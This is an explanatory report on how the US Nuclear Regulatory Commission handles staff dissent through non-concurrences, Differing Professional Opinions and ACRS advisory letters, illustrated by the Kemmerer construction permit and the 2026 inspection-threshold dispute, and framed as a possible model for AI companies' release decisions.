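# Staff dissent and independent committee letters at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and their use for AI

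## How does the NRC reach a safety decision, and where can an objection enter?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Its decisions rest on the work of staff engineers and scientists, who sometimes think the agency is about to get a safety question wrong, or already has. The NRC gives them two formal ways to object in writing. An employee who helped write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence before the agency issues it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) against it. Both are part of the NRC's Differing Views Program. Separately, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a committee of outside experts, reviews reactor applications and publishes its advice in letters.

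Companies that train the most capable AI models have similar disputes between people who think a system is safe enough to release and colleagues who do not. Whether the NRC's channels are worth copying depends on three separate tests: whether people raise objections that reach someone with the power to act, whether anyone judges those objections on their merits, and whether the decision changes when the objector is right.

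A channel can pass one of these tests and fail another. An agency could collect every objection and answer none of them seriously, or study each one carefully and still sign the document because the schedule leaves no time for changes. A high rejection rate also proves little, since some objectors are wrong. To know whether decisions change when they should, we have to find out who was right, and with reactors that can take many years.

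### Who decides

"The Commission" means the group of up to five commissioners who head the agency. They set policy, and for a new power reactor they decide whether the staff may issue a construction permit. The Executive Director for Operations (EDO) runs the agency day to day and supervises most of its offices. Mike King holds the post, according to the NRC's *Office of the Executive Director for Operations*. Each office has a director, and the Commission itself appoints the directors of the main licensing offices, according to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The technical reviewers, several layers further down, are engineers and scientists who check an application within their own specialties, such as accident analysis or earthquake hazards.

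The NRC reorganised on 15 June 2026. Its *Changes Ahead* gives the aim as a more direct reporting chain with a single point of accountability for each line of business. Applications for advanced reactors now go to a new office, where a licensing division issues the permits and engineering and science divisions supply the reviewers (NRC, *Office of Advanced Reactors*). These divisions all work under one director, who also has to meet a timetable. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued in May 2025, requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and enforces the deadline by limiting the fees it can recover, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting* (2026) slides show five applications on schedules of 13 to 18 months and more than 20 further applications expected within two years. A reviewer whose doubts would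 delay a permit is therefore raising them with people who are accountable for the delay.

The plan in the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* also moves management of the dissent programme from the Office of Enforcement, which will no longer be a separate office, to a new office that oversees operating reactors. The programme's managers still sit outside the office that issues advanced reactor permits, but when someone disputes an inspection decision at an operating plant, the managers may now work for the director whose decision is in question.

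The NRC may also have fewer experienced staff left to object. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### One application, from filing to permit

Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1, in Wyoming, went through the whole construction-permit sequence between 2024 and 2026. It is an 840-megawatt (thermal) reactor cooled by liquid sodium, whereas nearly all US power reactors use water. The developer, TerraPower, applied through a subsidiary. Because the case predates the reorganisation, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation issued the permit; the Office of Advanced Reactors would do so today. A construction permit lets the company build the plant, but it must apply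 separately for an operating licence to run it.

**The applicant's safety analysis.** TerraPower filed its application on 28 March 2024. The main part was a preliminary safety analysis report, which sets out the design, the hazards and the reasons for thinking the public would be safe. The company must give the staff grounds for a favourable finding, and they can withhold one without showing that the plant is dangerous. To grant a permit for an unfinished design, the NRC must find that the applicant has described the main safety features, that the missing detail can reasonably be supplied later, that a research programme will address the open safety questions, and that there is reasonable assurance of answers by the time construction ends. It must also find that the company can build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

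This resembles what other industries call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ACRS listed the adequacy of the "overall safety case" among the things it examined. Kemmerer came closer to a safety case than earlier US power reactors had. TerraPower used a method in which the applicant works out accident sequences, estimates how often each would occur and how much harm it would do, and compares the results with a target curve. The applicant then classifies equipment by its importance to safety and checks that the plant has several layers of protection. King (2025), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, called Kemmerer's licensing basis the first fully risk-informed one for a power reactor that the NRC had reviewed.

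The resemblance is limited because a US applicant must also satisfy the regulations item by item or obtain an exemption. The staff granted four exemptions for Kemmerer. They determined that the application met all the applicable rules and acceptance criteria, and then concluded that the permit would not endanger the public. A dissenter would therefore probably find it easier to win by arguing that a specific requirement is not met than by arguing that the argument as a whole is weak.

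**Acceptance and the chance to request a hearing.** The staff accepted the application for detailed review on 21 May 2024. On 4 June they published a notice inviting anyone with a stake in the matter to request a hearing. King reported that nobody did. A petitioner with an admissible complaint could have obtained a ruling that bound both the applicant and the staff. The public could still comment at meetings and on the draft environmental statement, but the staff only had to consider those comments.

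**Staff questions.** Where the reviewers found the application incomplete, they conducted an audit, in which they questioned TerraPower in meetings and collected supplements to the application. For example, TerraPower had not yet done its full probabilistic analysis of earthquake risk, so the reviewers examined what would happen if several pieces of equipment failed together, and estimated the radiation doses if nothing were done to reduce them. TerraPower then revised how it classified and treated equipment for earthquakes, including the piping that carries sodium. Most technical objections probably end this way, with the applicant changing something and the reviewer having no dissent to file. The questions are not formally binding, but the applicant has every reason to answer them because it needs a favourable finding, whereas reviewers have no such leverage over their own managers.

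**The safety evaluation and concurrence.** The staff write up their findings in a safety evaluation. According to the NRC's *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*, they had drafted the sections and identified the gaps by February 2025, and in August managers, lawyers and the ACRS began reviewing an advanced version. Before the agency issues such a document, it collects concurrences, which are sign-offs from each responsible reviewer and manager. A reviewer who disagrees can refuse to sign and file a non-concurrence. This process is meant to ensure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered", according to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, but the manager can still approve the document over the reviewer's objection.

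To save time, the staff asked the agency's lawyers to look at the parts they thought riskiest. The lawyers gave advice on some chapters and checked a limited number for legal objections, and the staff marked others as needing no legal review. King maintained that this sped up the work without compromising safety, and that may well be true. But it lets the staff who write the chapters choose which ones a lawyer can object to.

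**The ACRS.** The committee normally receives the advanced safety evaluation after the staff's managers have approved it, although its subcommittees can start earlier on portions that are ready for release. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) lists the first Kemmerer subcommittee session, on 8 and 9 October 2025, as open to the public. The full committee took up the application in November. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) covered the application and selected portions of the safety evaluation. It supported the permit and named matters that needed special attention before an operating licence is issued, including sodium fires and proof that the passive cooling works.

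A member who disagrees with the committee's letter can attach signed comments. The law requires the committee to report on every application of this kind, but neither the letter nor the comments bind the Commission. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that limits the committee to the reviews the agency considers mandatory and ends the automatic referral of licence renewals. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

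**The Commission's decision.** The NRC (2025) announced on 1 December that the final safety evaluation had found no safety issue that would rule out a permit. King's paper went to the commissioners on 18 December. The law requires a hearing on every power reactor construction permit, even when nobody contests it, and the commissioners held Kemmerer's in writing. They sent nine questions in January 2026 and authorised the permit on 4 March, and the NRC staff issued it on 9 March.

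The commissioners' decision binds everyone, but they do not redo the engineering. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) explains that they consider whether the staff's review was sufficient, and will not "second-guess" its technical findings unless the review is incomplete or inadequate, or the record explains the findings too poorly. One question the commissioners asked was whether existing fire-protection standards suit a plant that contains large amounts of sodium. The staff and the company both answered that the standards were good enough for a construction permit and that the details would follow with the final design, and the commissioners accepted this. The commissioners' standard of review is discouraging for an employee who has lost an argument inside the staff, because they will not re-examine a technical disagreement unless it reveals a gap in the record.

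A common answer in the Kemmerer papers is that an issue can wait for the operating licence. This is often fair, since the permit approves no design feature, but the company expects to finish building in February 2031, and a design flaw will be much more expensive to correct by then. The staff covered some of the open questions with six permit conditions, one of which requires annual reports on research into how sodium reacts with the molten salt that stores the plant's heat. The worry about who reports to whom applies to applicants as well, and another condition requires the company to assign quality assurance to people with enough independence from cost and schedule to make their own decisions.

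### The other ways in

Most disagreements start with an informal talk between an employee and a supervisor, as the NRC expects. The NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015) also lets any employee take a concern to any manager or commissioner without the immediate supervisor's approval. Commissioners may have to decline the conversation if it concerns a proceeding in which they act as judges, which can include a dispute over a licence. An employee can also take a safety concern directly to a member of the ACRS, which then forwards the matter to the responsible office.

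The Inspector General audits and investigates the NRC, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes this work as independent oversight of the agency's operations. Employees can take complaints of reprisal to the Inspector General, the US Office of Special Counsel or the Department of Labor. The Inspector General can expose a badly run review but does not decide whether a reactor gets its licence.

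People outside the agency have two main legal routes. Under NRC regulation 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may petition the agency to modify, suspend or revoke an existing licence, and an office director normally answers. In a contested hearing, a person or group whose interests the licence would affect argues specific objections before a presiding officer. The officer's ruling binds the parties, but they can appeal to the Commission. New procedures with strict deadlines apply to contested cases that the agency announces from 3 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

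| Channel | Who may use it | When | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal discussion | Any employee | Any time, preferably early | The supervisor |
| Open Door Policy | Any employee | Any time, with limits during proceedings | The manager or commissioner approached |
| Non-concurrence | An employee who helped to write or review the document | While the document is a draft | Managers responsible for the document |
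| DPO | Employees and contractors | Once the agency has a position | A senior manager, normally after a panel review; the EDO decides most appeals |
| Inspector General | Anyone | Any time | The Inspector General's own staff |
| 2.206 petition | Anyone | Once a licence exists | Normally an office director |
| Contested hearing | People or groups whose interests the licence would affect | After the NRC announces the chance to seek a hearing | A presiding officer, then the Commission on appeal |

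## How does a reviewer object before a decision is signed?

Managers must normally answer a non-concurrence before they issue the document in dispute. The NRC (2020) set out the rules in Management Directive 10.158 of November 2020. Managers were still citing it in July 2025, and in February 2026 the agency followed its rule on telling the commissioners about an objection. Under the directive, the director of the Office of Enforcement hears appeals from employees whose filings the programme has rejected, and managers must consult that director before signing a disputed document early. Since the June 2026 reorganisation, both jobs presumably fall to the office that took over the programme.

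### Filing the objection

An employee can file an objection only while a document is circulating for formal sign-off, and only if they wrote it, contributed to it, are assigned to review it or are on the list of people who sign it. Nearly any document qualifies, including administrative ones. The exceptions are personnel decisions, matters for collective bargaining and allegations of misconduct, which go to the Inspector General. Other employees can ask to take part, and managers may agree if they think the person has information that would improve the decision. The manager who will sign the document can also invite someone to file, on the theory that it is easier to argue before the decision than after it.

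Contractors cannot use the process. A contractor who finds a flaw in a draft can raise it informally, persuade an employee to take it up, or wait and file a DPO.

The employee must first try to settle the matter by talking to colleagues and managers, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If that fails, they tell their supervisor and the document's signer that they intend to file, and normally submit the form within five business days. The Differing Views Program manager then checks that the employee is eligible.

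At this stage the programme manager may also attempt a "rapid resolution", usually a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker, sometimes with lawyers or other technical staff. If they agree on a way forward and the employee withdraws the filing, the case closes. Only the employee can withdraw it, and without agreement the formal process continues. This is probably the easiest way to get a paragraph changed. But nobody has to write an evaluation of the objection, so a reviewer who finds the same problem two years later may have little to consult.

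### Form 757 and the people who answer it

The formal process uses Form 757, which has three sections. In Section A, the employee explains the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and the alternatives. The employee also chooses whether to ask for a written evaluation and whether to ask management to consider publishing the form. If the employee does not ask for a written evaluation, managers must still read the objection and sign to confirm that they considered it, but they need not explain their answer.

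Section B is for the employee's immediate supervisor, who can comment or join the objection. The supervisor then sends the form to everyone on the sign-off list.

Section C contains the agency's answer. A coordinator, who is supposed to be neutral and to understand the subject, first writes a summary of the issues and gets the employee to agree to it. The agreed summary makes it harder for managers to answer a weaker objection than the one they received, but it also stops the employee from adding new points later. The coordinator then consults the people involved and writes an evaluation that an independent reader should be able to follow. The completed form goes back to everyone on the sign-off list, and anyone who has already signed can withdraw their signature.

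The approver, normally the senior executive one level above the document's signer in the same chain of command, makes the final decision. The NRC introduced this arrangement in the 2020 revision. The approver can send the document back for changes or leave it as it is. The employee then chooses whether to concur. An employee who still objects must continue any assigned work on the document, but can file a DPO on the same subject after the agency issues the document.

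The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025) is a completed Form 757 that shows these steps in practice, although the agency blacked out much of the technical argument. The reactor vendor GE-Hitachi had asked how the NRC interpreted a regulation that affects its BWRX-300 design, and the dispute was over what counts as "safe shutdown". Managers told the technical staff to draft a letter giving an interpretation that some of the staff thought the regulation did not allow. Three employees, one of them a branch chief, filed a non-concurrence in April 2025, with help from a fourth. They argued that the letter would relax a requirement the agency had interpreted consistently for about 50 years, and that the agency should make such a change only through formal rulemaking.

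The supervisors' comments were short. One wrote that he had read and understood the objection, and another wrote that he had no responsibility for the document. The third was herself one of the objectors. The approver, Greg Bowman, was a deputy director of the office that was going to issue the letter. He consulted an expert in the NRC's research office and the agency's lawyers, and on 14 July he concluded that the letter needed no change.

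Bowman gave the objectors a proper answer, replying under all five of their headings. But he declined to examine in detail the earlier licensing decisions they had spent several pages on, because he thought the question was what the regulations required. They had also cited the outcome of a previous non-concurrence, and he replied that it set no precedent. Without the blacked-out passages, an outsider cannot tell whose reading of the regulation was better.

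### Rules that strengthen or weaken an objection

The directive sets no time limit for finishing a non-concurrence. The document's due date sets the schedule, and the signer should move that date if the objection needs more time. Managers must not blame the objector for the delay, but the passage on reprisal covers only "reasonable" delays, and a manager under pressure could dispute what is reasonable. Due dates will also be harder to move now that new reactor applications have an 18-month deadline.

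The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC continue to scale its responses to the safety significance of each objection. This is sensible when everybody agrees how significant the issue is. But the objector and the managers often disagree about that, and the managers would then be deciding how much attention to give the objection by assuming that their own view of its significance was right.

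Normally the signer waits for the approver to complete Section C. In a "rare circumstance" the signer can issue the document first, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The directive does not define "rare circumstance" or give that director a veto. Issuing the document early removes the main advantage of a non-concurrence over a DPO, which is that the text can still change, and the objector then has to ask the agency to reverse itself.

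An employee who prefers to disagree more quietly can ask to come off the sign-off list, and the agency then removes their signature block from the official copy. The supervisor must tell the signer and the other reviewers about the disagreement before the document goes out, but the employee gets no written evaluation of the objection, and later readers will not know that a reviewer declined to sign. Managers may not take someone off the list to stop them from filing a formal objection.

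Other kinds of disagreement also leave no trace on the official copy. If an objector is satisfied by the changes and signs, the copy shows an ordinary concurrence. If an objector withdraws the objection partway through, they must either concur or be removed from the list. The NRC keeps the forms in both cases, but anyone who judged the level of dissent from the signed documents would underestimate it.

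An employee can ask for a non-concurrence form to be public or private, but managers decide, and private forms can still be sought through freedom of information requests. When the agency asks for public comment on a document and the related non-concurrence is public, it must mention the objection in the official notice. The employee can also discuss an open case at a public meeting of the ACRS after coordinating with their managers.

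The rule for commissioners is stricter. When the EDO sends them a signed document that was the subject of a non-concurrence, the EDO must include the non-concurrence form. The EDO can choose only whether to mention the objection in the document itself. The commissioners should therefore see every objection that an employee pursued to the end of the process, even though the public may not see any of them.

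### The objection to the new inspection threshold

A dispute about inspections at operating reactors shows what can happen when an objection reaches the commissioners. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, when NRC inspectors find that a company has broken a requirement or fallen short of a standard, they decide whether the problem is "more than minor". The company must still correct a minor problem, but the inspector does not report it as a finding. More serious problems become findings, which the agency grades green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing significance. The great majority are green.

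In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) asked the commissioners to approve cutting inspections at each site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. He also asked them to raise the threshold for a finding. Inspectors would generally need to show an actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system out of service. A problem that might later cause a shutdown, or that reduced a safety margin without disabling the equipment, would usually count as minor.

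The argument for the change was that inspectors were applying the old criteria inconsistently. For example, they had to decide whether a problem could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event", and people with similar training could disagree. The number of green findings had also differed noticeably between the NRC's regions, with the largest differences in 2013.

King's paper would also have ended a team inspection held every two years to check how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, would have taken over the task. Over ten years, inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the relevant procedure. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team inspection.

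The paper's sign-off table shows that Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, refused to concur on 7 October 2025. The other three regions had signed by then. King noted in the paper that the staff had considered a non-concurrence about the screening process, and he attached the form and management's resolution as an enclosure for the commissioners only. This non-concurrence is case NCP-2025-006. It is unrelated to NCP-2025-003, the published form about the BWRX-300 letter.

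The NRC's *SECY-26-0014* (2026) came out on 18 February without that enclosure. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* gives the best public account of the objection. He reported the concern that the higher threshold and the loss of the team inspection would together be a major departure from a system in which oversight increases step by step. Small problems could go unrecorded and uncorrected until they had caused larger ones. The voting record was released on 26 March, the day after the decision, according to the NRC's *VR-SECY-26-0014* (2026), so outsiders could not have learned of the concern from his vote in time to comment.

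Management's direct reply is not public either. The closest thing is the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, another enclosure to King's paper. The summary does not mention the non-concurrence, but NRC document numbers normally include a date, and the summary's number corresponds to 9 October 2025, two days after Region III refused to sign. The main paper and the first two enclosures have numbers from early September, so it seems likely that the staff added the summary at least partly because of the objection.

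The staff acknowledged that a strict test of actual impact could make it harder to track repeated failures and declining safety culture, but they thought four features of the programme would compensate. Resident inspectors would stay at every plant, the NRC would keep inspecting all the same subject areas, engineers would still visit every year, and inspectors would have more time to follow up selected problems and could call in a team to do so.

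The staff also credited their colleagues' "diverse perspectives" with several changes to the criteria. The original version would have counted only some failures of accident-mitigation equipment as more than minor, while the final version covered all inoperable equipment. Inspectors could report an unusual case, such as a recurring problem or a large loss of margin, if headquarters agreed. Inspection reports would also list noteworthy problems below the new threshold so later inspectors could check whether the company had fixed them. Some of these changes address the worry Crowell described, but there is no public evidence of which ones came from the non-concurrence.

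The commissioners approved the higher threshold on 25 March 2026. They also kept the team inspection but cut it to once every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). *Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) puts the inspection at 35 hours a year for each site, compared with no guaranteed hours under the staff's proposal.

It is hard to tell from the votes how much credit the objection deserves for this partial victory. Crowell cited it when he argued for keeping the team inspection, but he was supporting a proposal that two other commissioners had made a week earlier. Wright wrote in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that he still believed in the team approach, as he had when the Commission considered the subject before. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, wanted the same result because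 finding and correcting problems is central to a plant's performance. Neither mentioned the non-concurrence. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, made a very similar argument about the combined effect of the changes, also without mentioning the non-concurrence. The objection may have helped, but the inspection would probably have survived without it. All four of these commissioners approved the higher threshold.

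The commissioners also weakened management's case for that threshold when they reduced the annual engineering visit to once every three years. The staff had relied on that visit as one of the four compensating features. Crowell had opposed any such reduction until the agency had reviewed how well the new programme worked. The non-concurrence was already closed when the Commission made the change, so nobody had to check whether the response to it was still valid.

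The new rules took effect on 18 May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A problem is still a green finding if the safety system remained usable only because of a repair or a temporary measure, and it is minor if the system remained usable without such help. This distinction matches one of the changes the staff attributed to internal comments, so at least some of the internal criticism ended up in the rules inspectors now use.

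A review board now settles staff disagreements about how to screen a problem, and the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight must approve the result. King's paper came from the same division, so a regional inspector who thinks the new threshold hides something important will be arguing with the people who proposed it. We do not yet know whether Region III was right to object. The staff plan to finish a review of the revised programme in December 2028, but that review will depend partly on problems that inspectors no longer report as findings.

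### Is it a problem that managers judge the objection?

A weakness of non-concurrence is that the approver belongs to the organisation that wants to issue the document. Bowman was reviewing a letter from a division in his own office. He may have been fair, but siding with the objectors would have meant overruling managers who reported to him and disappointing a company that was waiting for an answer. He consulted an expert from another office, which the directive does not require.

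The arrangement is weaker still for the most important documents. The approver normally ranks above the signer, but when the EDO signs, the approver is normally the head of the office that prepared the document. In the inspection case, this would have been the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whose staff wrote the proposal. The EDO could have appointed a deputy instead, but either approver would have been judging a paper that their boss, the EDO, was about to sign.

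The best reason to accept this is that a line manager can order a change to the draft the same afternoon, whereas an independent panel would need time to learn the subject and then have to persuade someone with authority. Once the document is out, the agency has a public position to defend, and companies may have started spending money because of it. The changes to the inspection criteria suggest that internal criticism can improve a draft before it is signed, even when the critics don't get what they most want.

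This seems a good trade when the objector has found a missing analysis or a badly set threshold, because the manager can fix either without losing much. It is worse when senior managers have already chosen the answer, as they had with the BWRX-300 letter. Assigning an outside technical adviser to every contested case would help somewhat, and Bowman's three-month review suggests this need not take very long. But the adviser would still be advising a manager with a stake in the result. An employee who wants someone else to examine the objection has to wait until the agency has issued the document and then file a DPO.

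## How does an employee challenge a decision already made?

An employee who files a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) normally gets a review by a panel of colleagues who, as far as possible, had no part in the disputed decision. The panel can only make recommendations, and the head of the office whose position is in dispute normally decides. The employee can then appeal, usually to the Executive Director for Operations (EDO).

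The NRC created the process around 1976, apparently because some of its staff had been raising technical concerns in public, according to a history in the NRC's *Internal Safety Culture Task Force Final Report Appendices*. In 1979 the agency put out a written policy for comment, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, which made speaking up a duty as well as a right and committed the agency to publishing every opinion with its final response. By the 1990s the process had a lower tier for "differing professional views", handled by offices and regions, and an upper tier for "differing professional opinions", handled by the Executive Director for Operations or the Commission. Travers (1999), in *Revision of Management Directive 10.159, Differing Professional Views or Opinions*, argued against tracking the lower tier centrally because some employees might keep quiet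 if they thought more senior managers would hear of their concerns. After a critical audit by the Inspector General in 2000, a review panel recommended in 2002 that the agency drop the lower tier, appoint a programme manager and simplify the appeal. The NRC (2004) adopted a single process in May 2004.

The NRC (2023) set out the detailed rules in Management Directive 10.159, issued that July. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency has since cut its target for finishing a differing professional opinion (DPO) case from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, so the directive's interim deadlines no longer fit the overall target. The magazine reported no change to the panel or the appeal.

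### Filing Form 680

A DPO can challenge almost any technical, legal or policy position connected with the NRC's mission, as long as the agency has set it out in a signed and dated document. The objector need not have worked on that document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an inspector who disagrees with a report on an inspection of the Oconee nuclear plant but took no part in the inspection. That inspector could file a DPO but not a non-concurrence.

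Several people can file together. Commissioners and their confidential policy aides cannot file at all. An NRC lawyer who represents the agency in a case cannot file about the matters in dispute there, although other lawyers in the same office can.

The employee must normally have discussed the disagreement with managers first, and must state on Form 680 who took part and roughly when, or why no discussion was possible. The employee then identifies the agency's position and the document that established it, and explains the disagreement and why it matters for safety or security. The employee also describes what could happen if the agency does not change course, proposes alternatives, and rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The form must also include the expertise a reviewer would need, and the employee can list possible panel members in order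 of preference.

Challenging a decision is a lot of work for someone with a full-time job. The NRC lets employees do it during working hours, but the employee and their immediate supervisor have to agree on how many hours it can take. A supervisor who helped write the disputed document could therefore end up negotiating how long the employee can spend criticising it.

Contractors can file about matters connected with their work for the NRC, and can ask for extra money if their contract does not cover preparing the form, but they cannot appeal. This seems hard to justify on safety grounds, since an outside specialist may understand an analysis better than anyone in the agency, and the office that disagreed will normally make the first decision. Only current employees can appeal, so someone who resigns while a case is open also loses that right.

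### Screening and the Tiger Team

The Differing Views Program manager screens the form with the director of the Office of Enforcement or, since the reorganisation, presumably with whoever took over that director's duties. As with a non-concurrence, the manager can try a rapid resolution first. No panel is needed if the head of the responsible office completely agrees with the objection.

The programme manager can ask a "Tiger Team" of specialists from across the agency whether the issue is new, how serious and complex it is, whether a meeting might settle it, and who should sit on a panel. The team's advice could prevent a panel if the specialists conclude that the issue is a repeat or belongs in another process. The Office of Enforcement has to make only "reasonable efforts" to exclude from the team people who helped to formulate the disputed position.

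An employee whose DPO is rejected at screening gets an explanation and a list of other options. The directive provides no appeal at this stage, whereas an employee can appeal a rejected non-concurrence to the director of the Office of Enforcement. The difference may exist because that director has already helped screen the DPO.

The NRC can reject a submission if it has already considered the issue as a DPO or declined to accept it as one, unless the employee presents significant new information. A new test result or an incident at a plant would presumably qualify, but a better argument from the same facts probably would not. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because otherwise a few determined people could take up the specialists' time indefinitely.

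Under the directive, an employee whose non-concurrence fails can raise the same concerns in a DPO once the document is out, and the DPO does not count as a repeat. The revised programme may weaken this option. Nuclear News reported that the agency will now check whether it has addressed the same issue before and, if so, will not spend new resources on it. If the people running that check decide that a completed non-concurrence has already addressed the issue, the employee will lose the chance of a panel review.

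### What the panel does

After accepting a case, the programme assigns the decision to an office director or regional administrator, normally the one whose staff produced the disputed document. The programme manager sets up the panel in coordination with that decision-maker, the director of the Office of Enforcement and the employee. Under the NRC rules of 2004, the decision-maker appointed the chair and a technical expert, and the chair picked the third member from three names supplied by the employee. By the time the NRC (2015) revised the directive, the programme manager had taken the lead in setting up the panel.

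A panel normally has three members, including one from a list of names the employee supplies. The NRC's *Values* page describes this member as "chosen by the employee", which slightly overstates the employee's role, since the employee cannot insist on a first choice. The director of the Office of Enforcement and the decision-maker can make the panel larger or smaller after consulting the Tiger Team. The directive does not guarantee the employee's nominee a place on a smaller panel.

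The panel's chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from another office, and must never be the employee's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No panel member should have authority over the employee. The panel should also exclude, "to the extent possible", anyone who helped to formulate the disputed position or has a conflict of interest. Departing from these rules requires the EDO's approval, but "to the extent possible" allows a good deal of discretion to include such people without it.

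The panel first tries to agree with the employee on what the dispute is about. It meets the employee, writes a short Summary of Issues and sends it to the employee for comment and agreement. If the employee does not respond within 10 business days, the panel can proceed on its own understanding of the form. The directive has no rule for an employee who responds but refuses to agree.

The agreed summary limits both the panel's review and any later appeal. To add an issue, the employee needs approval from the director of the Office of Enforcement and the decision-maker. Otherwise the employee has to raise it informally or file another DPO. An employee who notices a second flaw while explaining the first may therefore need permission to add it from the manager whose office is accused of both.

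Within those limits, the panel can examine records, interview people and get help from other offices. For difficult questions, it can consult the ACRS or an outside body such as a national laboratory. It should disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. If it finds other problems, it can report them to the office head in a separate memorandum, which need not go into the case file.

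The panel then writes a report detailed enough for an independent reader to follow, with conclusions and recommendations, and should give the employee a copy. The directive allowed 75 business days from the panel's appointment to its report, more than three times the longest current target for an entire case.

### What the manager decides

The panel's conclusions do not bind the decision-maker, who can also consider other information and talk to anyone with relevant knowledge. If the report seems incomplete or unclear, the decision-maker can ask for an addendum. The request must be in writing and copied to the employee, so a manager would find it difficult to pressure the panel this way without leaving evidence.

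The employee receives a memorandum containing the decision, the reasons for it and any follow-up actions. The NRC requires enough detail for an independent reader to understand the decision, but does not specifically require the manager to answer each of the panel's recommendations. A manager could therefore explain the agency's position clearly without addressing the panel's best point.

Even a favourable decision may not lead to a quick change. The decision-maker assigns the follow-up work in a separate memorandum, and the responsible office sets the completion dates. If the work belongs to another office, its head must agree to it. The employee must be told about delays and given a revised schedule, and the director of the Office of Enforcement can report serious or repeated delays to the EDO. The directive does not cancel the disputed position while this work goes on.

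### The appeal

An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal on Form 690. The EDO decides appeals about positions taken by offices that report to the EDO, and the Commission decides appeals about those taken by offices that report directly to it. A dispute about reactor safety therefore usually ends with the EDO.

The original decision-maker first writes a statement of views on the contested points and can ask the panel for help, which could put panel members in an odd position if that manager rejected their advice. The EDO or the Commission can then review the case in any way they consider appropriate and need not appoint a new panel. They should consider meeting the employee before they rule, and the employee can ask for an initial meeting separate from the one with the panel and the decision-maker. The employee cannot appeal further.

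The permitted grounds for appeal seem to have narrowed. The 2004 version told employees to concentrate on "procedural or technical weaknesses" in the decision, while the 2023 version mentions only technical flaws. An employee who thinks that the agency chose an unsuitable panel, or that the manager barely read its report, may have to present this as a technical flaw. They could also complain to the Inspector General, but the Inspector General does not decide the appeal.

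### Does the disputed decision stay in force?

The directive does not suspend a decision, or stop a company from relying on it, when an employee files a differing professional opinion (DPO). For example, a company can keep building under a disputed construction permit. The employee must also do any assigned work connected with the decision.

Under the 2023 timetable, a differing professional opinion (DPO) case could have taken 227 business days, or more than ten months, if the DPO, the filing of an appeal and the appeal itself each used all the time allowed. This is a good argument for faster reviews, because if the objector is right, every extra month leaves an unsafe decision in place and makes it harder to reverse.

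Urgent cases are a partial exception. If an issue appears to pose an immediate risk to public health or safety, the programme manager advises the relevant managers to act and, where appropriate, informs the EDO and the Commission. They can then act "as appropriate", but the directive does not specify who must decide whether to intervene, or how soon. In an emergency, an employee would probably do better to call a senior manager under the Open Door Policy and fill in the form afterwards.

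The programme manager gives the same warning when a DPO may be directly relevant to a decision pending before the Commission. But the directive also does not allow DPOs on issues that the Commission is reviewing. The two provisions are consistent if an employee can use a DPO to challenge an established staff position on which the commissioners are relying, but not the proposal they are about to vote on. On that reading, the Region III employees who objected to the new inspection threshold could not have used a DPO to contest it before the vote, and non-concurrence was the right process for them.

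When the EDO sends the commissioners a document associated with a DPO, the case file must go with it. The agency normally assembles this file after the case closes, so the rule works better for finished cases than for open ones. In a contested hearing, the DPO decision-maker consults the agency's lawyers and decides whether to notify the licensing board about a relevant DPO. The board's judges may therefore have to rely on the manager whose office is defending the disputed position to tell them that one of its experts disagrees.

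As with a non-concurrence, an employee can discuss an open DPO at a public ACRS meeting after coordinating with management. The staff must tell the committee that this is an individual's view and that managers have not yet reached a decision. This may be the directive's most useful provision for an employee who fears that nobody outside the management chain will hear the argument in time.

### Confidential filing

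An employee who wants to stay unidentified can give an unsigned DPO to a manager, or to the programme manager, who then acts as a surrogate, submitting the form and relaying messages between the employee and the other participants. Someone in the agency therefore always knows who the employee is. The programme does not accept fully anonymous filings, but the agency may refer them to the Inspector General, the Office of Investigations or the staff who handle safety allegations.

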